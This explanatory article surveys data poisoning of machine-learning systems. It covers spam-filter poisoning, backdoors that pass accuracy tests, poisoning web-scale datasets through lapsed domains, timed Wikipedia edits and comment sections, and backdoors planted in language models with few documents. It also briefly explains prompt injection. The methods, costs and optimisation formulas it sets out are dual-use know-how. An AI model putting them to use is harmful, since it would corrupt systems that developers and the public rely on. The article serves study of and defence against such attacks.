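# Data poisoning and attacks on learning algorithms: how they work, what defences achieve, and what a legal robustness duty could mean

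## How an attack on training works, and the terms used to describe it

Machine learning builds software by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of those examples so that the finished software behaves as an attacker wants. It is part of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on such systems at every stage of their life. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a vocabulary of the field published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines poisoning as any attack during the training stage. The publication distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker controls part of the training data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model itself, for instance by changing its internal numbers or supplying a corrupted ready-made part.

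### From examples to parameters

SpamBayes is an open-source email filter simple enough to work through by hand. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked it in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). The filter learns from messages already labelled as spam or "ham" (legitimate mail). For each word, it computes a score from s, the share of spam messages that contain the word, and h, the share of ham messages that do.

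score = s / (s + h)

A word found only in ham scores 0 and a word found only in spam scores 1. The filter pulls the scores of rare words towards a preset value, because a few messages are weak evidence. For a new message, it combines the most telling scores into one number between 0 and 1. By default, it labels the message ham if that number is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise. The word scores are the filter's parameters, the numbers that are set during training and determine what the program does.

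Suppose the training mail holds 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and the word "tender" appears in 2 of the spam and 20 of the ham. Its raw score is 0.09. An attacker then sends 101 junk messages containing the word, and the filter's owner correctly labels them all as spam. The score rises to 0.83. A more common word, present in 50 spam and 500 ham messages, also starts at 0.09, but 101 junk messages containing it would raise its score only to 0.23, because many more of the original messages contain it. The attacker does not need to break into a computer, and the formula works as designed throughout.

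A neural network has millions of parameters or more, and a person can't usually read off what any one of them means. The fitting follows the same principle, though. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write it as a search for the parameters Θ that make a sum as small as possible:

Θ* = arg min Σᵢ L( F_Θ(xᵢ), zᵢ )

Here F_Θ is the network, xᵢ is an example, zᵢ is its correct label, and L is the loss, a measure of how far the network's answer is from the label. In practice, training finds only an approximate minimum. Each example contributes one term to the sum, so when an attacker adds examples, training settles on parameters that fit those too. The sum doesn't record who supplied an example or why, so a careless user's mislabelled email affects the parameters just as an attacker's does. Poisoning differs from such mistakes because it is deliberate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity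 in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets the AI Act as also separating accidental failures from attacks.

### Where an attacker can act

An organisation that filters its staff's mail might collect messages and their labels, train the filter on them, test it on messages it has held back, release it, and repeat the cycle every week to keep up with new kinds of spam.

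Attackers have the most opportunity to interfere when training data is being collected. Nelson and colleagues assume only that the attacker can get some messages into the training set, which for email means sending them. They limit the attacker further by assuming that the attacker writes the body of a message but not its headers, and that the victim labels every attack message as spam. If a filter learns from user reports, the attacker can supply labels as well. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes spammer groups reporting huge amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

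Training depends on code, software libraries and often somebody else's model. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) distinguish three arrangements. The owner may train a model from scratch on collected data, fine-tune a model that someone else has trained, which means training it further on new data, or hand the whole job to an outside company. In the first two arrangements, a typical attacker alters some of the data. A malicious outside company can change anything, including the parameters directly, and the owner never learns what data it used.

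Testing is an obstacle for the attacker, but the test can also be poisoned if the held-back messages come from the same user reports as the training mail, because the attacker's false labels are then in both sets and a poisoned filter scores higher by agreeing with them. Bursztein advises keeping a separately curated set of attacks and normal content that every new version must classify correctly before launch.

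After release, the attacker can send messages to the filter, see how it responds, and use that knowledge when the weekly update reopens data collection. Documented cases follow this pattern. Microsoft put its chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and took it down within a day, after users had taught it offensive language. On VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious files, someone submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family so that the service would misclassify it. Vassilev and colleagues note that in these incidents, as in the Gmail ones, the attackers acted after the first release and relied on continuous updating. They also call poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it requires some control over training. That seems right for a closed dataset, but much less so for a system that learns from whatever the public sends it.

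### Attacks that leave training alone

Evasion means fooling a trained model with a crafted input. Bursztein describes a spammer who noticed that Gmail displayed only the last of several repeated attachments and added an earlier, invisible one full of reputable web domains. The trick exploited how the filter read a message, and it worked without changing the filter's parameters.

Prompt injection is an attack that arose with language models, in which text in the model's input overrides the instructions of the application's developer. It works because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The attacker may type the text or, in indirect prompt injection, leave it in a web page or document that the system will read. A related attack exploits retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents when it receives a question and gives both to the model.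 If one of those documents contains a false claim, the model may repeat it, even if the document contains no hidden instructions.

A practical way to tell these apart from poisoning is to see whether removing the attacker's text ends its effect. Once the false document is removed from the store, the next answer no longer draws on it. Deleting the 101 junk messages from the mail archive, however, leaves the filter just as inaccurate until someone retrains it.

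The literature uses these terms more loosely. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) lists retrieval as a point where poisoning can happen, along with pretraining and fine-tuning. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) groups poisoning with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety rules. A single planted web page can also inject instructions into a system that reads it and become training data if a developer later collects it.

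### What the attacker wants

Some attackers want general degradation, also called indiscriminate or availability poisoning. Nelson and colleagues filled their attack messages with words likely to occur in legitimate mail, so that the filter would learn to treat ordinary vocabulary as a sign of spam. Attack messages using 90,000 words from Usenet discussion groups caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail when they made up 1% of the training set. The spammer gains because the user gives up on the filter and sees the spam again. The attack messages were so long that, at 2% of the training set, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined.

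A targeted attack aims at one input or a small group of inputs and can leave the others unaffected. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to stop a recipient from seeing a rival's bid, and so sends the recipient spam containing the rival's company name, products and staff names. They tested this attack on 20 target emails, using 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000. An attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in the target email changed its classification 60% of the time.

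A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In the spam filter, the trigger might be an odd phrase that gets any message through. In images, it can be a small patch or a barely visible pattern. In text, it can be a word, a sentence or even a style of writing (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*). With language models, an attacker does not always seem to need control of the later input, although Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks that need control of both that input and the training data. Their own examples include a model that produces bad summaries whenever a query contains a certain phrase, which an unsuspecting user could easily type.

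Papers label these goals differently. Nelson and colleagues classify the vanishing bid as an availability attack, because it blocks legitimate mail, while the NIST vocabulary classifies targeted attacks as integrity attacks. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) treats a backdoor as one kind of targeted attack. Cinà and colleagues treat general degradation, a single planted error and a backdoor as three separate goals. Their scheme is probably the most useful, since the three leave such different traces.

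### The threat model

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and controls. A claim that a system "resists poisoning" means little without a threat model.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the system, through grey-box to black-box, where the attacker can at most send queries and see the answers. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows the training data, the design of the model and the parameter values at every step of training, which is close to the most that a white-box attacker could know. Hardly any real attacker knows that much, but researchers use the assumption because a defence that holds against such an attacker also holds against a less informed one with the same access. Cinà and colleagues explain that black-box attackers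 mostly train a similar model on similar data, design the poison against that model, and count on the effect carrying over to the real one.

In the spam attacks, an attacker who knows more about the victim's email can include fewer words. An attacker who knows only which language the victim writes in has to include a whole dictionary, while one who knows the target email needs only the words in it.

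Access means what the attacker can alter. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) separates attackers who can change only the labels, only the content of the examples, or both. Changing only the labels is called label flipping. An attack that leaves every label correct is called clean-label, and *SAGE* (2026) rates it the stealthier kind because it survives an inspection that would expose a flipped label. The dictionary messages fit that description in one respect, since they really were spam, so their labels were correct.

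The attacker's budget can be given as a count or a rate. The poison count is the number of poisoned items, n_p. The poison rate is their share of the whole training set, n_p / (n + n_p), where n is the number of clean items. With 101 attack messages and 10,000 clean ones, the rate is 1%. With a million clean ones it is about 0.01%, although the attacker has done the same work. Which figure determines success has to be found by experiment, and for language models the count seems to matter more. The cost in money is separate from both figures. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* gives the example of industrial sensors, where compromising one more device costs next to nothing because a few suppliers serve everyone and many devices share a flaw.

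### Why a backdoored model passes its tests

Two measurements describe a backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test cases that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the model behaves as the attacker intended. For a backdoor, this rate is measured on test cases that contain the trigger.

In the outsourcing scenario of Gu and colleagues, the owner accepts a model if its accuracy on held-back data reaches an agreed level. The attacker therefore needs the model to reach that level and also to misbehave on the trigger. Gu and colleagues explain why this is possible by describing two networks side by side, one doing the intended task and the other only looking for the trigger, with a final step that lets the second overrule the first. The attacker can't add a network without the owner noticing, but can look for parameters that make the single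 agreed network do both jobs. In their traffic-sign experiments, a network with a backdoor reliably recognised triggers such as a yellow sticky note on a stop sign, and lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean images.

An accuracy test can miss a backdoor. Suppose a clean spam filter and a backdoored one each classify 1,960 of 2,000 held-back messages correctly, a score of 98%. If the trigger phrase occurs in one ordinary message in a million, those 2,000 messages almost certainly don't contain it, so the score doesn't show how either filter responds to it. Now suppose someone who knows the phrase adds it to 200 spam messages, and the backdoored filter lets 190 of them into the inbox. The attack success rate is then 95%. A clean filter would also let a few of the 200 through, so the figure is most useful when compared with the result of the same test on an unpoisoned filter. The owner has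 no obvious way to run that test without knowing the phrase.

General degradation, by contrast, lowers the standard performance figures, so Vassilev and colleagues consider it usually detectable. Gu and colleagues make the same point about an earlier attack on jointly trained networks, which poisoned 10% of the data and caused one class to be misclassified 99% of the time. They note that a validation set would have shown the damage.

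Backdoor experiments on language models use the same two measurements and sometimes a third. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) adds near-trigger accuracy, which measures how often the model still behaves normally on inputs resembling the trigger. Both near-trigger accuracy and clean accuracy stayed high. This precision helps the attacker, because a backdoor that was also activated by similar inputs would be easier to discover by accident.

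### A short history

In 1993 Michael Kearns and Ming Li put bounds on the error that an adversary controlling a given fraction of the training data could cause. The first known attacks date from 2006 and misled programs that learned to recognise computer worms. The work on SpamBayes followed two years later. Battista Biggio and colleagues then attacked support vector machines, classifiers that draw a boundary between two classes. They first flipped labels, and later calculated, step by step, which poisoned examples would raise the model's error most. In 2017 *BadNets* brought backdoors to image classifiers, and for some years most research was on images. A 2022 review by Cinà and colleagues, which covered more than 100 papers published over 15 years, still dealt mostly with computer vision. Attacks on text models had begun by then, and the research now extends to large language models, both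 in pretraining and in the later training that turns them into assistants.

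## How malicious data gets into a training set

Most poisoning experiments begin with the attacker's examples already in the training data. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) criticises this because large developers keep their datasets private and researchers often don't justify assuming that an outsider could alter them. The criticism is weaker for data that developers collect from the open web, where researchers have measured what an outsider could do.

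### Web addresses that change hands

The publishers of many large image datasets release only a web address and a caption for each picture, because storing and redistributing other people's pictures is expensive and raises privacy and copyright problems. Anyone who wants to train on such a dataset downloads the pictures from the original sites, perhaps years later. By then some of the sites' domain names have lapsed, and whoever buys one can put a different picture at the old address.

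When a dataset is published as a list of image addresses and captions, an attacker can buy a lapsed domain on the list and change the images there, but can't change the captions or add addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning because the publisher and the later user see different content. In 2023, control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned pictures, would have cost less than $60 a year. New datasets had the same weakness. On the day COYO-700M was released, lapsed domains holding 0.1% of its images were on sale for under $1,000, because domains had expired during the nearly one year it took to collect the dataset.

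Carlini and colleagues tested whether anyone still downloaded these lists by buying six lapsed domains for each dataset they studied and logging the requests without serving any pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a simulated attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) made the resulting model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

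To check whether anyone had already carried out this attack, Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed owner and now served different pictures. They found none in LAION-400M and one in an older dataset, and it belonged to a domain speculator who was showing advertisements.

The maintainers of six datasets have since added cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that allow a downloader to reject any picture that has changed. Checking the hashes closes this route, but it also rejects many harmless images. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded one 2018 dataset again in 2023, 2.9 million of its 3.3 million images were still online but only 1.1 million matched the originals, mostly because sites had resized or re-encoded the others. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes.

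### Edits timed to a Wikipedia snapshot

Developers who train on Wikipedia use periodic copies of it, because the site forbids crawling its live pages. Volunteers undo a lot of vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random moment rarely ends up in a copy. But the copying process follows a public schedule and goes through the articles in a fixed order. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. A malicious edit made shortly before that moment stays in the copy permanently, even if a volunteer soon removes it from the site.

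They combined these predictions with 18 months of records on how quickly editors undo changes, and estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. Across the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%. They don't expect anyone to reach these rates, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals. They made no edits themselves to test the estimates.

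### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open collection for training language models, while 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) chose comment sections as a way into Common Crawl, where outsiders can add text to pages they don't own. They assume the attacker is an ordinary web user who has software for posting automatically and doesn't know which pages a developer will collect.

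Graf and colleagues estimate the chance that one attempted comment ends up in the training data by multiplying three probabilities, each assuming that the previous step succeeded.

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

For the first probability, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 release of Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them.

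Next, a text extraction program removes menus and other clutter from a web page's code and keeps the prose. Graf and colleagues replaced the real comments in stored copies of web pages with planted ones averaging 37.5 words, then ran the extraction program that Dolma 3's developers use. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

Filtering removes far more. Dolma 3's rules on length, repetition, blocked addresses and similar matters let through 28.8% of the pages with comments. An English-language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1% of what remained. About 5.5% of the pages with comments therefore passed all three filters.

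0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13% of attempts succeed, or one in 750. (The paper's introduction has 0.15%.) Experiments on language models have planted backdoors with as few as 250 documents, and an attacker who wants that many in the final data has to try this number of pages:

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000

Most of those attempts fail immediately because the page has no comment section. The attacker would post only about 6,300 comments (250 / (0.719 × 0.055)), and software can do both the searching and the posting.

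The planted text had little effect on whether a page passed the filters. Pages with their natural comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than the poisoned ones. The filters score a page as a whole, so a short comment passes or fails with the rest of the page. That would also explain why Graf and colleagues gained little from having a language model repeatedly rewrite the comments using the filters' results as feedback.

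The real success rate is probably lower than 0.13%, because the 3.4% includes pages where only registered users can comment. In Graf and colleagues' breakdown of comment platforms, about 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account. Counting only those lowers the inclusion rate to about 0.03% and the number of pages to about 820,000. Moderators and spam filters would stop more, but Graf and colleagues couldn't measure how many because they tested posting only on private copies of WordPress, the most common platform, to avoid harming real sites. Other developers' crawlers and filters may be stricter or laxer than Dolma 3's. Even so, Graf and colleagues think automated posting could handle between 100,000 and a million pages, and the corrected figure is within that range. Their remark that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than all of Wikipedia is less convincing, because an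 attacker would have to try every page in the archive to reach that amount.

Buying advertisements on other people's pages failed as a way to get text into training data. Advertising networks fill most slots through an automatic auction that runs when a visitor's browser loads the page, but Common Crawl saves the page without running that code. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in its archive and found that 92.9% were empty and none contained a text advertisement. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most slots filled, but three quarters of them held a sealed frame, a separate page within the page whose content the surrounding page can't read. The words in those frames never reached the extracted text. The few slots with readable text contained only Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray computer code, none of it written by advertisers.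 Networks use frames to keep advertisements separate from the host page, and the protection against poisoning is an unintended side effect.

### Shared datasets and user feedback

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on much smaller datasets, often made up of questions with good answers, and many people publish such datasets for reuse. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, lists both pretraining and fine-tuning data as things an attacker may manipulate. An outsider can publish a useful-looking dataset with a few bad examples in it, or contribute bad examples to someone else's. If a developer picks that dataset, the examples skip the filtering that web comments go through, and they make up a larger share of the fine-tuning data than they would of the pretraining data.

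How often a developer would pick it is unknown, and nobody seems to have produced an estimate like Graf and colleagues' for this route. Laboratory studies are of limited help. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* records for each attack whether the attacker trained the poisoned model or only supplied data. An experiment in which the attacker does the training can show that a model is able to learn a backdoor, but it can't show whether an outsider could have got the data into the training set.

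The other way for malicious data to get in is through feedback. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers. Where some of those ratings come from ordinary users, a group can coordinate to submit dishonest ones, as spammers did with their reports to Gmail. There is no publicly confirmed case of anyone poisoning a large language model through ratings or a shared fine-tuning dataset.

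### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison data openly, as a protest. Poison Fountain, which appeared in January 2026, gives website owners links to hide in their pages. Crawlers that follow the links collect a practically endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs. According to Futurism, the project's website cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that machine intelligence threatens humanity, and adds, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". A source told the news site The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) describes a milder aim, to draw attention to how vulnerable AI systems are.

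No published evidence shows that Poison Fountain has affected any model. Futurism questioned at the outset whether many sites would adopt it and whether AI companies would simply filter the material out. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents the 250-document result as a sign that poisoning may be easier than people thought, and protesters can take it as encouragement that a little sabotage will have a large effect. But those experiments planted backdoors, which is a different goal from making a model worse at everything, so they don't show how many documents that would take.

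Some tools alter work to protect it from unauthorised use. Nightshade makes barely noticeable changes to a picture that make it harder for a model to learn from, and Glaze also alters images to protect them from use in training. CoProtector does something similar for open-source code. Silverer, from Monash University and the Australian Federal Police, lets people alter their photographs so that others can't use them for deepfakes. *This free font "poisons" AI* (Foley, 2026) describes ShieldFont, a free typeface intended to pollute unauthorised training. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, offers a related feature that is more of a decoy than a poison and leads unwelcome crawlers into a maze of AI-generated pages. According to an account quoted in *AI Data Poisoning* (Schneier, 2025), the pages are realistic but irrelevant and are meant to waste the crawler's computing resources.

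The case for protest poisoning is that it responds to an earlier wrong, which Thomson sees as an intrusion on the moral rights of artists and users. Three Monash University researchers, in an article republished by Stuff (2026), compare it with workers' sabotage and with civil disobedience, which philosophers have defended where lawful practices cause serious injustice. They accept that it may break computer misuse laws in the US or UK, and they quote John Rawls's remark that civil disobedience stabilises a constitutional system although it is illegal by definition. But Rawls also required civil disobedience to be public, a condition that poisoning fits poorly when it works only if the developer doesn't notice it.

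The main objection to poisoning as protest is that it could hurt people the protesters aren't targeting. The Monash researchers admit that people trust AI systems too much, so a poisoned model could spread the harms the protesters oppose. In August 2026 TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* added that the big companies clean and review their data, while systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks. If so, the poison is more likely to reach systems the protesters never meant to affect. Flooding the web with false statements also misleads human readers. The objection is much weaker against artists who alter only their own pictures, because the person most likely to suffer is a developer who took the pictures without asking, and the tool works even if it only makes them useless for training.

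### Incidents outside the laboratory

The attacks on Gmail's spam filter and on VirusTotal remain the clearest real cases of data poisoning. Reports about language models are harder to interpret, because a chatbot that searches the web can repeat a planted claim without having been trained on it.

The case that news reports called the first AI poisoning attack probably involved a web search rather than poisoned training data. In November 2024 a user asked ChatGPT for a program to trade cryptocurrency. The code it produced sent his wallet's private key to a scam address, and within 30 minutes of running it he had lost about $2,500. The scammers had spread documentation for their fake service across GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that programmers trust. heise's *ChatGPT* blamed poisoned training data. An editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning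 risk* notes that the user's screenshot shows a list of sources, which suggests that ChatGPT had just searched the web. The dates support this explanation, since the scam domain was only two months old and the training data of GPT-4o, a main ChatGPT model at the time, ended in October 2023.

Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025), in *Scam2Prompt*, started from that incident and tested models without web search. They collected 28,570 pages from databases of known scams, used language models to turn them into more than 265,000 plausible programming requests, and gave the requests to four commercial models. On average, 4.24% of the resulting programs contained a malicious address. All four models produced addresses from the same 2,029 scam domains, although three companies had trained them. Newer models wrote malicious code for 12.9% to 47.3% of a set of 1,377 requests. Chen and colleagues had chosen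 those requests because the earlier models all failed on them, so the range isn't an estimate of everyday risk.

This is the best evidence that malicious web content ends up inside commercial models, though it is indirect, because Chen and colleagues could see only the models' output and not their training data. All four models wrote malicious code for 3,150 of the original requests, but 1,991 of those requests named a known scam site, which a model could have copied. The other 1,159 are stronger evidence, but even there the scammers may have been targeting people without intending to affect any training data. The malicious content would then be contamination rather than poisoning, though still dangerous.

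Several other widely reported cases appear to involve live search rather than training data. A journalist published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, and leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. That is far too soon for a developer to have collected the page, trained on it and released the result, although Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) presents the case as poisoned training data. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary included the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies, after members of a Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI posted the story. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that the language model had absorbed the story. The false answer has apparently since disappeared. Reddit took no action against the group, saying it is clearly satire.

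The Pravda network, a large group of websites that mass-produce Russian propaganda, is a more serious case. The monitoring company NewsGuard found that popular chatbots repeated the network's claims. The Ukrainian Week's *Data poisoning* (2025) treats this as corruption of the chatbots' data, but the finding doesn't show whether the chatbots learned the claims in training or looked them up when answering. Lakera, a security company, lists a January 2025 case in which text planted on GitHub allegedly gave a DeepSeek model a backdoor. The evidence is the model's answers, and nobody outside DeepSeek has checked the training data.

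There is no publicly confirmed case of an outsider deliberately changing the behaviour of a major language model through its pretraining data. This offers little reassurance, because secrecy about training data makes it hard for attackers to know whether their text got in and prevents everyone else from finding out. A backdoor would also leave no incident to report if nobody had typed its trigger.

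## How a few altered examples change what a model learns

An outsider who gets text or pictures into a training set usually controls a tiny share of it. How much harm that share can do depends on how far a single example can shift the result, which is easiest to see with an ordinary average.

### From an average to a fitted line

Take 1,000 honest measurements that average zero, and let an attacker add 10 more, each of size M. The new average is

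10M / 1,010 ≈ M / 101

If M is 1, the average moves by about 0.01. If M is 101,000, it moves by 1,000, although the attacker still controls only 1% of the data. A single planted value moves the average by M / 1,001, so one is enough to put the average anywhere if M has no limit. Discarding the most extreme values before averaging removes most of the attacker's influence, and some robust training methods use this idea.

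SpamBayes is less exposed, because its word scores come from counts and each message adds at most one to a count. A fitted line behaves more like the average. For a line y = ax, the usual least-squares method gives the slope

a = Σ xᵢyᵢ / Σ xᵢ²

Suppose 1,000 honest points lie exactly on y = x and their squared x-values add up to 1,000, so that a = 1. The attacker adds one point at x = 100, y = −100:

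a = (1,000 − 10,000) / (1,000 + 10,000) ≈ −0.82

One point out of 1,001 has turned a rising fitted line into a falling one. It has so much influence because it lies far from the other points, where a small change in slope changes the error a lot.

An attacker can't enter an enormous number into an image classifier's training data, because each pixel value has a fixed range and each label is one of a few classes. The attacker therefore has to choose the examples more carefully.

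### The attacker's optimisation problem

Choosing the best poison is an optimisation problem with another one inside it. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, state it for a single target image. In a slightly more general form, and with the symbols used earlier for training, it reads:

P* = arg min A( Θ*(P) ), over all allowed P

Θ*(P) = arg min Σ L( F_Θ(x), z ), over all Θ, summing over every (x, z) in D ∪ P

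D is the honest data, P is the attacker's set of examples, and D ∪ P is the two combined. As before, F_Θ(x) is the model's answer to example x, z is the label, and L is the loss. Θ*(P) is the set of parameters that training produces when P is in the data. A is the attacker's own loss, which is low when the trained model does what the attacker wants. If the attacker wants one picture misclassified, A measures how far the model's answer for that picture is from the attacker's chosen wrong label. For a backdoor, A averages the same quantity over inputs that contain the trigger. If the attacker wants to degrade the model generally, A is the negative of the model's loss on ordinary test data. The threat model defines which P are "allowed" by specifying how many examples P may contain, whether their labels may be false, and how far each picture may differ from a natural one.

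To score one candidate P exactly, the attacker has to train a model from start to finish. To improve P, the attacker also needs to know how a small change in each pixel would affect the final parameters. This means working backwards through the whole training run, which is roughly 100,000 steps in Huang and colleagues' setting. The attacker also doesn't know which random numbers the victim's training will start from. Labels are difficult for a different reason, which is that they can't change by small amounts. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 labels out of 1,000, so *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) uses a greedy method that flips whichever label does the most damage, retrains, and repeats.

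Huang and colleagues look only two training steps ahead, adjusting the poisoned pictures so that the attacker's loss falls over those steps. They average the adjustment over 24 networks at different stages of training so that the poison doesn't depend on the quirks of any one network. Making 500 poisoned pictures took about six hours on one graphics processor. The pictures also worked against models trained on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose inner workings the researchers couldn't see.

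An attacker only needs a P that works, even if it isn't the best possible one. The approximation is a bigger problem for a defender, because a failed attack may just mean that the attacker searched badly. In 2017 Muñoz-González and colleagues found that their method of tracing back through training didn't work on deep networks, and concluded that these networks were more resilient to poisoning than other learning algorithms, but MetaPoison succeeded against them three years later.

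### Label flipping

Wrong labels scattered at random do surprisingly little damage. *Understanding the Security of Deepfake Detection* (2021) reports that the accuracy of a classifier of real and fake faces fell by only 0.07 when 37.5% of its training labels were wrong. Among the training faces similar to any given face, correct labels still outnumbered wrong ones. When half the labels were wrong, the classifier classified every face as real.

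A single well-chosen example can greatly increase a model's error. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) describes a classic experiment in which a linear classifier was trained on 100 images to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 7 and 1. The attack copied an image of one digit, gave it the other digit's label, and then altered its pixels step by step in whatever direction raised the classifier's error most. A formula gives that direction for this kind of classifier, because the solution changes smoothly as a training point moves. Adding this one image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, while the false label alone raised it much less. As the attack progressed, the bottom of the 7 straightened until it resembled a 1.

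This was close to a best case for the attacker. Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew all the training data, and one poisoned image among 101 is a poison rate of 1%. They also had to cap how far the image could move, because the error surface of a linear classifier has no upper limit, much like the average when M is unlimited.

An attacker can also concentrate the false labels on one small class. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of recognising vehicles by sound, relabelling 48 trucks as cars made the model mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks were only about 3% of the data, so misclassifying all of them could lower overall accuracy by at most about three percentage points. The 48 labels were 0.5% of the training set but, on those figures, about a sixth of the trucks. The result is surprisingly strong given that about five in six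 truck labels were correct, and the experiment would be worth repeating on other data.

### Correctly labelled examples that mislead

Clean-label poisoning, which leaves every label correct, exploits how a neural network represents a picture. The network's early layers turn the pixels into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer draws a boundary between classes using only those features. Two pictures that look quite different to a person can have nearly the same features.

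Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, looked for such pairs deliberately. Suppose the attacker wants the model to call a particular fish a dog. The attacker starts from an ordinary picture of a dog, b, and solves

p = arg min ‖g(x) − g(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖², over all pictures x

where t is the picture of the fish, g(x) is the list of features for picture x, and ‖ ‖² is a squared distance. The left-hand term makes the features of p match those of the fish, and the right-hand term keeps p looking like the dog. The number β sets the balance. An honest person then labels p "dog". Training moves the boundary until p is on the dog side, and the fish, which has almost the same features, usually ends up there too.

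Shafahi and colleagues tried this on a network that other researchers had already trained, retraining only its last layer on 900 pictures of dogs and 900 of fish. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each with a different target, and a single poisoned picture succeeded every time. Average accuracy on other pictures fell by 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. They explain that the perfect success rate depended on the set-up, because the last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training pictures (1,801) and could therefore always fit the poisoned one.

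A single poisoned picture failed when all the layers of another network were retrained, because the early layers learned to separate the poison from its target. But using about 50 poisoned pictures, each blended with a faint copy of the target, made the network misclassify birds as dogs about 60% of the time.

Later tests were less favourable to the attacker. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, reproduced this attack with 50 poisoned pictures and got a 92% success rate. The rate fell to 51% when they randomly flipped and cropped the training pictures, which is routine practice. A related attack's success rate fell from 88% to 19%. Some of the supposedly clean pictures were visibly damaged, and one of a cat was unrecognisable. These results suggest that an attack's success rate also depends on how the model is trained. They don't show that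 ordinary training is safe, because the attacks hadn't been designed for those conditions, and MetaPoison appeared in the same year.

### Why a model learns a trigger

In the classic backdoor experiment, Gu and colleagues took images of handwritten digits, brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of some copies, and gave those copies a false label. They tried all 90 ways of making one digit pass for another. In every case the network gave the attacker's answer on at least 99.9% of test images with the bright pixel, while its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The attack worked when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set. However, Gu and colleagues sometimes had to change the training settings, which an attacker who only supplies data can't do. The drop in accuracy on clean images can also be larger. When the trigger was a sticker of a bomb, their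 traffic-sign network's average accuracy on clean images fell from 90.0% to 87.1%.

The corner pixel was dark in every clean image, so any weight attached to it was multiplied by zero. Training could therefore make that weight arbitrarily large without changing the model's answers on clean images. In the poisoned images, the label did not match the digit's shape, and the bright pixel was the only feature that always accompanied the mismatch, so using it lowered the loss. Gu and colleagues found that some of the small pattern detectors in the network's first layer responded specifically to the trigger.

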